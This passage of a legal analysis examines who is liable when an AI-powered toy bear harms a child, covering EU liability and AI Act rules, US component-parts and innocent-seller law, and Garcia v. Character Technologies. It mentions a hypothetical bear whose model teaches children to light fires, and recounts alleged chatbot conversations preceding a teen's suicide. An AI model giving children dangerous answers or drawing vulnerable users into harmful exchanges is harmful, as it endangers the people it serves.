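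Article 11(2) closes much of that gap. It removes the defence if the defect is due to a related service, software or its updates, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. An API often lets a customer request either a fixed version of a model or the newest one. If the Shenzhen firm asked for the newest, it consented to the June change in advance. If it asked for a fixed version and the supplier replaced it anyway, the firm could argue that it never agreed. But control also includes the ability to supply updates, and under recital 19 a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer keeps that ability. A firm that can rewrite the bear's prompt or switch its model overnight would find it hard to deny having control.

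The supplier would find it equally hard to rely on the date of sale as a defence. If the model is software, the supplier is itself a manufacturer and controls its own updates. If the model is only a related service, the Shenzhen firm's control over the service is enough to defeat that defence, because Article 11(2) applies to every economic operator. Under Article 7, courts must also consider when a product left its manufacturer's control, and a remote model arguably never leaves it. The family could therefore ask the court to judge the model as it was on the day it answered the child.

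An update that the device maker truly did not control would raise a different problem, because Article 8(1)(b) covers only components integrated within the maker's control. The family might then turn to Article 8(2), which treats as the manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available. But it is doubtful whether a supplier makes a bear available again by changing its model when the bear is already in the child's bedroom. A court would have good reason to interpret control broadly, because otherwise a supplier might improve its legal position by changing a model without telling anyone.

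The supplier may also leave an old model running after releasing a safer one. Under Article 7(3), the newer model does not by itself make the old one defective. But if the supplier learns that the old model teaches children to light fires and neither repairs nor retires it, the family can argue that the bear lacked an update needed for safety.

### The American component parts doctrine

American courts decide similar cases under the component parts doctrine, which generally protects the supplier of a sound component from liability for what another company builds with it. Many of them follow section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, under which a supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration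 makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* shows that California's standard jury instruction uses the same two grounds.

In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (Drowota, 2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 after a federal appeals court asked whether the state recognised the doctrine. McArthur Davis worked at a Memphis factory where Sharp made microwave ovens on a line of six Komatsu presses. Each press had a light curtain, a beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. Orii, another company, had drawn the line's layout to Sharp's specifications. The layout put an unloading robot inside the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis was reaching in for a piece of scrap when a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. The federal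 trial court had ruled for Komatsu because it found that the presses themselves were not unreasonably dangerous.

The main reason for the doctrine is that a supplier should not have to study every product its customers design. Drowota quoted earlier judges who feared that suppliers would need an expert in each customer's line of business, and one who thought the cost outweighed the benefit of giving plaintiffs "an additional pocket to look to for recovery". The family in the bear case is looking for another defendant who can pay. A model supplier with customers in medicine, law and toys can make the same objection, probably with more force than a maker of presses. But Komatsu no longer had the press once it was installed, while a remote model runs on the supplier's own machines and the supplier may be able to read the conversations.

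The American rule is wider than the Directive in one respect. Under section 5, a supplier that helped design a dangerous bear around its model could be liable even if the model was not defective, whereas Article 8(1)(b) always requires a defective component. A European family would have to argue that the supplier had helped to "develop" the bear and was therefore one of its manufacturers.

### Fine-tuning, reviewing and monitoring

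According to the official comments on section 5, a supplier substantially participates if, for example, it designs a component to perform specifically as part of the finished product, helps change the product's design to accept the component, or plays a substantial role in deciding which component suits the product best. Building to the buyer's specifications is not enough by itself, and neither is providing technical services or advice about a component.

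Suppliers often offer fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a customer's examples. If the Shenzhen firm uploads bedtime stories to an automated service, the supplier is doing little more than building to a buyer's specification. But if the supplier's engineers choose the examples, test the result with children's questions and adjust the bear's prompt, they are designing a component for that bear. Many relationships will fall between these cases, and emails between the companies may matter more than the contract in determining the supplier's role.

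Reviewing an application before granting access is weaker evidence that the supplier helped design the product. A supplier that only checks a form against its policies is deciding whether to accept a customer. The evidence is stronger if the reviewer recommends a particular model for a talking toy or requires certain filters, because the supplier is then helping to decide which component suits the product and how to fit it.

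Monitoring traffic usually starts after the product is designed, so it fits section 5 poorly, but it may give the supplier knowledge of a danger. A company that sees a toy giving children dangerous answers and does nothing will have more trouble defending a negligence claim than one that never monitored its traffic. This could discourage suppliers from monitoring, which is a reason for courts not to treat monitoring alone as participation. But a supplier that can see the danger and switch off the model within minutes has a power that the suppliers in the older cases lacked.

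### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the component parts doctrine to a chatbot. Megan Garcia brought the case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide that February. The facts below come from her complaint, and the judge had to accept them as true at that stage.

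Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk with artificial characters, and at the time it was rated for ages twelve and up. He talked mostly with characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone, and he gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024, his parents took away his phone because of his declining mental health and his behaviour. Five days later he found it, exchanged affectionate messages with one of the characters, and took his own life moments later.

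Garcia sued Google as well as the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The founders had worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. Google refused to release the model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November to form Character Technologies. In May 2023, Google agreed to provide the company with cloud computing and specialised chips. In August 2024, Google paid for a licence to the company's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired both founders.

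The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She noted that Garcia had complained about the content of the conversations, but also that the app did not verify ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent material and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. She allowed the product claims to proceed so far as they arose from such design defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as extending to AI the reasoning that courts had applied to social media platforms.

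The ruling on Google matters for other model suppliers. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app's model was "invented and initially built at Google". To show that Google had participated in integrating its technology, she pointed to the chips and cloud services, alleging that there would have been no product without them. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in integrating them. She held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google was liable as a component maker. She also allowed a separate claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies, and dismissed only the claim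 for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it", while Garcia's lawyer called the ruling on Google historic. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggested that the tragic facts and the novelty of the technology had confused the judge. The reasoning about cloud services seems open to challenge, because renting out computing power resembles the technical services that do not count as participation by themselves. Garcia's case was stronger because she also alleged that Google had contributed to the model.

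Unlike Google, an ordinary API supplier undeniably supplies the model, so a claimant can skip the dispute over whether it provided a component and concentrate on whether the model was defective. But the supplier usually has no shared history with the toymaker, no engineers moving between the two companies and no specially arranged infrastructure, so substantial participation is harder to prove. The American lawyer for the burned child would therefore do better to argue that the model was defective, and use participation as a secondary argument.

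No court decided whether Google had made a component. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia, and *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the settlements as agreed "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it for good cause, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026). Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) links the bankruptcy to the lawsuits and to trouble earning revenue. Even a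 company once valued at a billion dollars may therefore be unable to pay later victims, which gives their lawyers a reason to also sue the larger company behind it.

### What suppliers must tell the firms that build on their models

Whether a defect lies in the model or in the toymaker's use of it can depend on what the supplier disclosed. The EU's AI Act regulates some of that disclosure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows the changes.

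Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to provide up-to-date documentation to firms that intend to build AI systems on those models. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, though suppliers may protect trade secrets. Regulators can ask for more, including details of training, testing and evaluation results. Suppliers of open-weight models are exempt from these documentation duties if they meet the Act's test for an open-source release. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

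The Shenzhen firm is a provider under the Act because it builds an AI system and sells it under its own name. On route D, the European retailer is the provider if it commissions the system and sells it under its own brand. Neither becomes the provider of the underlying model just by connecting to it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a firm that retrains a model becomes its provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original, which is far more than a toymaker would need to train a model on stories for a toy bear.

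Under Article 25, an importer, shop or other business becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use, it must then cooperate with the new one, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give.

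These rules may not help with the bear. An AI system built into a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Under recital 7 of the Omnibus, it performs a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so being inside such a product is not enough. A model meant to chat with children probably fails that test, although a filter meant to stop dangerous answers might pass it. The Omnibus also postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, so a child hurt before the duties apply could not claim that they were breached.

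The AI Act's duties are owed to regulators and business customers, and breaching them does not by itself entitle the burned child to compensation. A supplier could be fined for sending the Shenzhen firm no documentation even if nobody was hurt. Perfect documentation would not rule out liability for a defective model, but the documents could be important evidence in the child's case. A clear warning that the model was unsuitable for young children would support the supplier's argument that the bear's design was at fault, though that argument would be weaker if the supplier had not disclosed a known failure.

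The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive assign responsibility separately. When a new provider takes over a high-risk system under Article 25 of the AI Act, the original provider loses that status only "for the purposes of this Regulation". It can still be liable under the Directive as the manufacturer of a defective component.

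## Importers, brand owners, representatives and warehouses as stand-ins for a foreign maker

The Shenzhen firm is far away and has only 50,000 euros. To win against the model supplier, the family must prove that the model itself was defective. EU law also lets the family sue certain businesses inside the EU, which are liable for a foreign product as if they had made it. An importer, for example, chooses the product, profits from it and has a contract with the maker, whereas the victim often has no connection with the maker.

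When a manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8(1)(c) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative liable alongside the manufacturer. A fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and ships orders, is liable only if there is neither an importer based in the EU nor an authorised representative. A table by Conventus Law therefore marks the warehouse as "subsidiary". The aim of these rules, according to recital 37, is "an enforceable claim for compensation". Any liable business owes the family the full 400,000 euros, however careful it was.

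### The importer and the shops

On route A, the German company that buys a consignment from Shenzhen is the importer, because it is the first to supply the bears on the EU market. Anyone who supplies them after that, such as a shop, is a distributor. A distributor is liable only if the family asks it to name a liable business in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. A shop that keeps its invoices can therefore usually avoid liability by naming its supplier, an option the importer does not have.

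An importer's size doesn't affect its liability. A gift shop that orders forty bears directly from Shenzhen is their importer, and is as liable for each one as a national wholesaler would be. If several companies import the same model, the family has to show which of them imported this bear. EU safety rules make that easier by requiring importers to put their name and address on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document.

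A remote model makes the importer's position riskier. Article 11(2) applies to every defendant, so the importer is liable even if the bear became dangerous only when the Shenzhen firm switched models months after the sale. The importer did not make that change and probably could not have noticed it. Its contract could require advance notice of model changes, but if the Shenzhen firm broke that term, the importer could recover no more than the firm can pay.

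The model supplier is a better source of recourse for the importer. Article 14 allows recourse against any business liable under Article 8, in accordance with national law. But the importer would have to prove that the model was defective, which the family could avoid by suing the importer over the bear.

### The responsible person

Product safety law often determines whether a foreign maker has a representative in the EU. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, nobody may sell a toy in the EU unless a business based there takes on certain safety tasks. The General Product Safety Regulation extended this rule to most other consumer products in December 2024. This business, known in the trade as the responsible person, can be the foreign maker's importer or authorised representative or, if there is neither, a fulfilment service provider in the EU.

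The responsible person checks that the maker has drawn up the required safety documents, keeps those documents available for the authorities, reports known risks and cooperates in removing them. Its name and contact details must appear on the product, the packaging, the parcel or an accompanying document. The role does not by itself create a duty to pay compensation, and Article 8 does not mention it. But Article 8(1)(c) lists every business that can fill the role for a foreign maker, so the responsible person's EU address is a sensible place for the family's lawyer to start.

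### The warehouse and the representative with no money

A fulfilment service provider offers at least two of four services (warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching) for goods it does not own. The definition excludes postal, parcel delivery and freight services, and the General Product Safety Regulation (European Union, 2026) uses almost identical wording. On route B, the marketplace's warehouse qualifies because it stores, packs and dispatches the bears. A carrier that only takes a sealed parcel from Shenzhen to Hamburg does not qualify, but the exclusion depends on the service, so a delivery company that also stores and packs bears for the Shenzhen firm would qualify for those bears.

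The warehouse operator in route B is not relieved of liability if the Shenzhen firm counts as the importer, because only an importer "established within the Union" has that effect. The firm is arguably an importer under the Directive, since it owns the stock until a consumer buys it and so makes the first supply in the EU. The Directive's definition, unlike the one in the General Product Safety Regulation, does not require an importer to be based in the EU. If the firm has no authorised representative either, the operator is liable for the whole loss, which the operator of a large marketplace's warehouse can probably pay.

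Now suppose the firm has appointed a representative, a one-person company that lets several hundred foreign makers use its address for an annual fee and has 5,000 euros in the bank. Under the wording of Article 8(1)(c), this appointment means the warehouse operator is no longer liable. The representative owes the family 400,000 euros and cannot pay. The family would be better off if the Shenzhen firm had broken the safety rules and appointed nobody, because they could then claim against the warehouse operator.

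This is only one reading of the text, and no court has ruled on it. Conventus Law's label "subsidiary" is consistent with this reading but does not settle what happens when the representative has no money. Two other passages support it. Recital 37 makes warehouses liable "only where no importer or authorised representative is established in the Union", and does not mention ability to pay. Article 8(5), on compensation schemes, deals separately with liable businesses that are insolvent. If lawmakers had wanted insolvency to move liability to the next business on the list, they would probably have said so there.

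The family's best reply is that appointing a representative only for show defeats the aim of providing an enforceable claim. A court might disregard the mandate if the representative had never seen the bear's safety documents and had performed none of its tasks. It would be harder to disregard a representative that did the paperwork properly but had little money, because the definition requires only a written mandate for specified tasks and a base in the EU. The 2019 regulation does require representatives to have the means to carry out their tasks, but keeping documents costs far less than compensating a burned child.

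A member state probably could not make warehouses liable in every case, because Article 3 forbids stricter national rules. In *Skov* (2006), which concerned eggs contaminated with salmonella, the EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark could not extend the producer's strict liability to a shop beyond the cases listed in the 1985 directive. The family could still sue the warehouse operator for negligence under national law, for instance if it kept shipping the bears after a warning.

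The Directive also leaves open when the representative must be appointed. If an appointment after the accident counted, a warehouse operator facing a claim could encourage the Shenzhen firm to appoint one quickly. It would make more sense to look at who held the role when the bear went on the market.

### The parcel from China

On route C, the parent who ordered the bear may be the only person in the EU who helped bring it in. The parent is still not an importer under the Directive, because only someone who supplies a product in the course of a commercial activity can place it on the market, and the parent was buying a toy for a child. The Shenzhen firm makes the first supply itself, so it is both manufacturer and importer, and the family has no additional party to sue. The carrier is excluded, and there is no EU warehouse.

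That leaves an authorised representative, which the law requires the firm to have. EU safety rules treat a product as available on the EU market once a seller aims an online offer at consumers there, so the bear needs a responsible person. With no importer or warehouse in the EU, only a representative can fill that role. If the family finds no EU address on the parcel, somebody has probably broken the safety rules, but that doesn't give them a defendant with money. They would be left with the Shenzhen firm, the model supplier and, in some circumstances, the marketplace.

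*Online Marketplaces and products from sellers in 3rd countries* (2024), a paper from the Danish chamber of commerce, Dansk Erhverv, described a similar loophole in product safety law. It blamed lawmakers for keeping decades-old definitions of terms such as "importer" and "placed on the market" after consumers had begun buying directly from sellers abroad. The Directive added warehouses to the list of liable businesses, but its definition of an importer is still written for businesses that bring goods in to resell them.

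### What EU customs reform would change

Customs law has its own definition of an importer, and the EU is changing it. According to *Who pays for the parcel* (2026), a factsheet from the European consumer organisation BEUC, 15 million parcels enter the EU every day. On 1 July 2026, customs rules stopped treating consumers as the importers of goods they order from abroad. The platform or its representative now pays the new three-euro duty on small packages.

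A wider reform followed in March 2026, when negotiators agreed on a new customs code. Dirk Gotink, who led the European Parliament's work on it, told reporters that its essential part was "to transfer liability for the product from the consumer to the importer" (Agence Europe, *European Parliament and EU Council decide to reform European Customs Code*). Parliament approved the code on 16 September (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight*, 2026), and it appeared in the Official Journal three days later as *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (European Union, 2026). On 21 September, The Brussels Times reported that it was in force (*EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point*, 2026).

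Under the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text that became the regulation, when a consumer buys goods from outside the EU at a distance, the importer will be either the seller or the platform that facilitates the sale, depending on their arrangements. The importer must ensure that the goods comply with the product rules that customs officers apply. It must also be based in the EU or act through an indirect customs representative there, a business that makes the customs entry in its own name and takes on the importer's obligations. These provisions apply from 1 July 2028. *EU Customs Reform*, by the toymakers' association Toy Industries of Europe, called a wait until 2028 too long and described the present situation as one "where no actor can be effectively held accountable".

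The reform will give customs officers somebody in the EU to hold responsible on route C, but it may not give the burned child a defendant. The new definition of an importer applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", and the Product Liability Directive keeps its own. If facilitating a sale were enough to make a platform an importer under the Directive, the Directive's separate, much narrower rule for marketplaces would be largely redundant for sales from abroad. The family could cite recital 15 of the Council's text, which lists the Product Liability Directive among the laws that importers should ensure goods comply with. That would be weak support, because the Directive governs who pays compensation and doesn't really set requirements that a bear could meet. The platform can also arrange for the Shenzhen firm to be the customs importer, which would leave the family with the same poor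 defendant.

The indirect customs representative may be more useful to the family. To act for a seller based outside the EU, it must be an authorised economic operator, a status that customs authorities grant only to businesses that are solvent and meet other conditions. Product safety law has no such test for authorised representatives. If the Shenzhen firm gave this business a written mandate, the family could argue that it was also the firm's authorised representative under the Directive, whose definition requires only a mandate from a manufacturer for specified tasks. Conventus Law's table describes the authorised representative as one under product safety law, but Recital 37 mentions that law only as an example, so the argument remains open.

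The reform may also move some sales from route C to route B. It creates customs warehouses for goods meant for distance sales, lets only especially trusted traders run them, and charges a lower handling fee on goods sold from them. The Council wants sellers to import goods in bulk so that customs officers can check them together. A fulfilment service provider has probably handled any bear that leaves from such a warehouse, and the family could sue that provider if the Shenzhen firm had no representative.

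### The retailer that puts its name on the bear

On route D, the European retailer is itself a manufacturer under the Directive, so the family does not need Article 8(1)(c). The definition in Article 4 includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured", which describes a retailer that commissions a bear from Shenzhen. It also includes anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name, trademark or other distinguishing feature on the product. Lawyers often call such a business an apparent manufacturer. The retailer is liable for the whole bear, including the model, and cannot avoid liability by naming the factory.

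The Court of Justice interpreted the equivalent words of the 1985 directive in *Fennia v Philips* (2022). A coffee machine made in Romania by a Philips subsidiary had caused a fire in Finland. The machine carried the Philips and Saeco trademarks, both registered by the parent company. The insurer Fennia compensated the owner and sued the parent, which replied that it had not produced the machine. The Court held that the parent was liable if it had put its name on the machine or let someone else do so, even if it had not presented itself as the producer in any other way. The Court reasoned that a company that lends its name to a product uses its reputation to make the product more attractive, and should accept liability in return.

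*Ford Italia* (2024) went further. A man in Italy bought a Ford Mondeo from a dealer in 2001, and its airbag failed to open in an accident that December. A German Ford company had built the car, and Ford Italia had distributed it. Ford Italia had not put any mark on the car, but the maker's trademark matched part of its name. The Court held that such a supplier counts as a producer if it uses the match to present itself to consumers as responsible for the product's quality, and so gives them the confidence they would have if they bought from the maker itself. In the bear case, a distributor in a similar position, such as a sales company that shares the toy's brand name, could not rely on the rule that protects a shop when it identifies its supplier.

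### Whether "powered by" makes a supplier the apparent manufacturer

Toymakers like to advertise the models they use, as FoloToy did when its website described Kumma as "powered by GPT-4o". If the Shenzhen firm printed such a phrase on the bear's box with the model supplier's permission, the family could argue that the supplier was an apparent manufacturer of the bear. If that argument succeeded, it would help the family considerably, because they would have to prove a defect only in the bear, not in the model.

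*Fennia* offers some support for this argument. A well-known model's name makes an unknown firm's toy more attractive, and under recital 36 the name's owner need only authorise someone else to put it on the product. But the name must present its owner as the manufacturer of that product. Most buyers would understand "powered by" as identifying what is inside the toy, just as a sticker on a laptop identifies the maker of its processor. In *Fennia*, the company sold the machine under the trademarks, and nothing on it suggested that Philips had supplied only a part.

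A small "powered by" line on the back of the box would probably not make the model's supplier liable for the toy bear. The result could be different if the model's name were the largest word on the front, or if the toy used it as its own name and the supplier had approved the packaging. A supplier whose name appears without permission has a good defence, though a weaker one if it learns of the packaging and does nothing.

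Some model suppliers require companies that use their models to credit them. Meta's licence for recent Llama models, for example, requires anyone who distributes a product containing them to display "Built with Llama" prominently on a website, in a user interface, in the product's documentation or in certain other places. A supplier that requires this credit cannot easily deny that it authorised it. But the phrase describes a component, and the distributor can put it on a website rather than on the product itself.

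### Who imports a remote model

Article 8(1)(c) also applies when a component's manufacturer is outside the EU, and makes "the importer of the defective product or component" liable. If the component is a battery, its importer is usually traceable. A remote model stays on an American server while questions and answers cross the border, so it is unclear whether anybody imports it.

The family does not need an answer on route A, because a defective model makes the bear defective and the German company is already liable as the bear's importer. The question matters more on routes B and C, where the bear may have no importer in the EU and the family would like a European defendant connected with the model supplier.

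Many large American suppliers have subsidiaries in the EU. A subsidiary that sells European customers access to its parent's model could be the model's importer for those customers, since it makes the first supply to them in the EU. On route D, the European retailer might buy access from such a subsidiary and pass it to the factory in Shenzhen. The family would then have a reasonable claim against the subsidiary. On the other routes, the Shenzhen firm would more likely have bought access from the American parent or an Asian affiliate. A European subsidiary that played no part in that supply would not be an importer just because it belongs to the same group.

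The Directive defines an importer as someone who places a "product" from a third country on the market. The subsidiary could also argue, then, that nobody can import a model that is only a related service, which is similar to the difficulty over the supplier's own liability. The family would reply that Article 8(1)(c) expressly covers importers of components.

The same uncertainty might help the supplier. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market. A supplier that sold model access to the Shenzhen firm could argue that it supplied nothing in the EU and that the firm alone brought the model there inside its toy. The family could answer that the supplier's server sent a reply to a child in Hamburg every time the bear spoke, and that this is a supply for use in the EU. This argument seems stronger for a remote model than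 for a chip sold once in Shenzhen, but no court has considered it.

The EU's AI Act may provide another defendant. Article 54 requires a supplier outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the market there, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative checks and keeps the model's technical documentation and deals with the regulators. Read literally, the Directive covers this representative, because it has a written mandate from a component's manufacturer to perform specified tasks. The representative would then be strictly liable for harm from a defective model, even if it had agreed only to handle paperwork.

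The literal reading seems more likely to prevail. A representative could object that lawmakers meant only representatives who deal with product safety, as Conventus Law's description suggests, but the AI Act is itself partly a product safety law, and recital 37 refers broadly to tasks "under Union legislation". A court may still hesitate to make a small compliance firm liable for every defect in a model that millions of people use. Such a firm may also be unable to pay the damages, which makes the supplier the more valuable defendant if the family can reach it.

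On route B, a warehouse operator stands in for the Shenzhen firm, so only an EU importer of the bear or a representative of that firm should relieve the operator of liability for the bear. The operator might argue that the model supplier's representative also relieves it, because Article 8(1)(c) refers to manufacturers of products and components in the same sentence. But it makes more sense to apply the provision's list separately to each foreign manufacturer.

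### Importers and own-brand sellers in Great Britain

The importer rule in section 2 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes a British wholesaler on route A liable. Since Brexit, this includes a wholesaler that buys its bears from the German importer, because goods from the EU now count as imports. On route B, the Shenzhen firm imports its own stock, and the Act does not make the warehouse liable. On route C, the parent imports the bear for the household and not for business, so the family has no importer in Britain to sue under the Act. A supplier that fails to identify the producer, the importer or its own supplier within a reasonable time can be liable, as under the Directive.

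A British retailer on route D is liable if it has "held himself out to be the producer" by putting its name or mark on the bear. This wording may be narrower than the EU's. A retailer that prints "made for us in Shenzhen" under its logo could argue that it told buyers somebody else made the toy. *Fennia* supports the opposite reading, but the Court of Justice decided it after the Brexit transition had ended, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it.

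The Law Commission has provisionally proposed adding fulfilment service providers, online marketplaces and UK authorised representatives to those who may be liable. Great Britain does not generally require foreign makers to have a representative, but according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on proposals to reform the UK's general product safety* (2026), the government may require a UK-based responsible person for higher-risk products. An overseas seller would have to appoint an authorised representative in the UK or agree that an importer would take the role. If Parliament adopted both proposals and, like the EU, made warehouses liable only when there is no representative, a representative without money could protect a British warehouse in the same way. Parliament could avoid this by making the representative and the warehouse liable together.

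### American importers and innocent sellers

American states rarely need a separate legal category for importers, because those that hold commercial sellers strictly liable treat importers as sellers. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a business that sells another company's product as its own is liable as if it were the manufacturer, which would cover an American retailer on route D. A warehouse that never owned the bear is generally not a seller, though courts disagree about marketplaces that also store and ship the goods.

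Many state legislatures have since protected sellers that had no part in causing the defect. Under these innocent-seller statutes, the victim must usually sue the manufacturer instead, unless the manufacturer is out of reach or cannot pay. The wording of that exception can decide the bear case. In Texas, a seller that did not make the product is generally not liable. The exceptions include sellers that helped design the product or knew of the defect, and cases where the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. A Texas importer would therefore want to show that the Shenzhen firm was subject to the Texas courts. It might also argue that a firm with 50,000 euros that pays its bills on time is not insolvent, even if it could not pay for this injury.

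Under Washington's statute, a seller takes on the manufacturer's liability if it marketed the product under its own brand name, or if the court finds it highly probable that the victim could not enforce a judgment against any manufacturer. Illinois courts dismiss a strict liability claim against an innocent seller once the seller has identified the manufacturer and the victim has sued it, but they can bring the seller back if the manufacturer proves unable to pay a judgment. Under Georgia's statute, a seller that is not the manufacturer is not strictly liable, even if the manufacturer is abroad or insolvent. A victim there would have to prove that the importer was negligent.

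The American exceptions depend on whether the victim can recover from the manufacturer, while the Directive makes an EU importer liable whether or not the manufacturer can be sued or can pay. A German importer therefore knows before it orders the bears that it can be held liable, while an importer in Texas or Illinois may not find out whether it has to pay until the lawsuit, because that depends on the finances of a firm in Shenzhen.

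## When an online marketplace is liable for what others sell on it

On route C, where the Shenzhen firm posts the bear from China, the only large business the family has dealt with may be the online marketplace where a parent found the bear, paid for it and would have asked for a refund. Whether the marketplace's owner must also pay for the burn depends on its role in the sale. On a single page of search results, the same company may sell some products itself, store others for their sellers, and only connect buyers with sellers for the rest.

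A marketplace that buys and resells bears is a shop like any other, and if it buys them directly from the Shenzhen firm, it also counts as their importer. If it sells them under its own brand, it counts as their manufacturer, like the retailer on route D. If it stores, packs and posts bears that still belong to the Shenzhen firm, as on route B, it is a fulfilment service provider and can be liable in the firm's place. Often, though, it only displays the firm's listing, takes the payment and passes on the order. *Product Liability and Online Marketplaces* (Fairgrieve, Busch and colleagues, 2024) compared how a range of legal systems treat such intermediaries and concluded that most did not make them liable.

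### Intermediaries under the old EU rules

The 1985 directive, which still governs bears placed on the EU market before 9 December 2026, does not mention marketplaces, so a claimant has to fit them into one of its existing categories. Fairgrieve and colleagues were unsure whether an intermediary was a "supplier", and the platforms deny that they are suppliers. They thought a marketplace that had stored the goods might count as an importer in Belgium, where the legislation refers to "any form of distribution". German commentators have argued that storing the goods does not make a marketplace an importer, because German safety law puts warehouses in a separate category.

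In 2020, the Paris Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a French company over a phone charger, bought on its online marketplace, that had exploded and injured the claimant. The court held that the claimant had not shown that the company was the charger's seller, producer or supplier, and cited the site's own terms, which described the company as an intermediary. The company had received the buyer's payment, but the purchase order stated that it was acting for a named seller.

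### The new rule step by step

Article 8(4) of the European Union's new Directive extends the rule for shops to online platforms that let consumers buy from traders. It applies only to a platform that is not already an economic operator, such as an importer or a fulfilment service provider. An intermediary becomes liable for the whole loss if four conditions are met:

1. The family cannot identify any liable manufacturer, importer, representative or warehouse in the EU.
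2. The platform presented the bear, or handled the sale, in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform itself, or a trader under its authority or control, was providing it.
3. The family asks the platform to name a liable business in the EU.
4. A month passes and the platform has not named one.

The condition about appearances comes from Article 6(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. The Act generally protects a company from liability for information it stores for others, such as a seller's listing, unless it knows of illegal content and fails to act quickly. Article 6(3) removes this protection against consumer protection claims when buyers would think the platform was behind the sale. Fairgrieve and colleagues doubted that the protection would have covered product liability anyway, because it concerns stored information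 and not a platform's part in distributing dangerous goods. If they are right, lawmakers could have extended liability further without contradicting the Act, at least for marketplaces that handle the goods.

The recitals of the Digital Services Act give examples of misleading presentation, such as a platform failing to show the trader's identity clearly, withholding it until after the purchase, or marketing the product in its own name. In *Louboutin v Amazon* (2022), a trademark case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question about red-soled shoes that other sellers advertised on Amazon. It told national courts to consider whether Amazon presented all offers in a uniform way, displayed its own logo as a well-known distributor, and stored and shipped the goods. A family could use the same kinds of facts to argue that buyers thought the marketplace was selling the bear, although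 the case did not decide who pays for an injury.

Fairgrieve and colleagues objected that a platform could avoid liability fairly easily with a disclaimer. A line in the terms and conditions should not be enough, since the average consumer seldom reads them, but a clear statement beside the price that a named firm in Shenzhen sells and dispatches the bear would probably be enough. This makes some sense if the purpose is to protect buyers from being misled. But it does little for the six-year-old, who never saw the listing and was equally exposed to the bear's answers with or without a disclaimer.

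### Naming a business that cannot pay

A marketplace with a misleading listing can still avoid liability by naming the right business in time. Naming the Shenzhen firm should not be enough, because the firm is outside the EU and Recital 38 refers to platforms that fail to identify an operator established in the EU. The marketplace should not succeed either if it claims the option Article 8(3) gives a shop, which is to name "its own distributor that supplied it", because nobody supplied the bear to the marketplace and the Directive's definition of a distributor excludes manufacturers.

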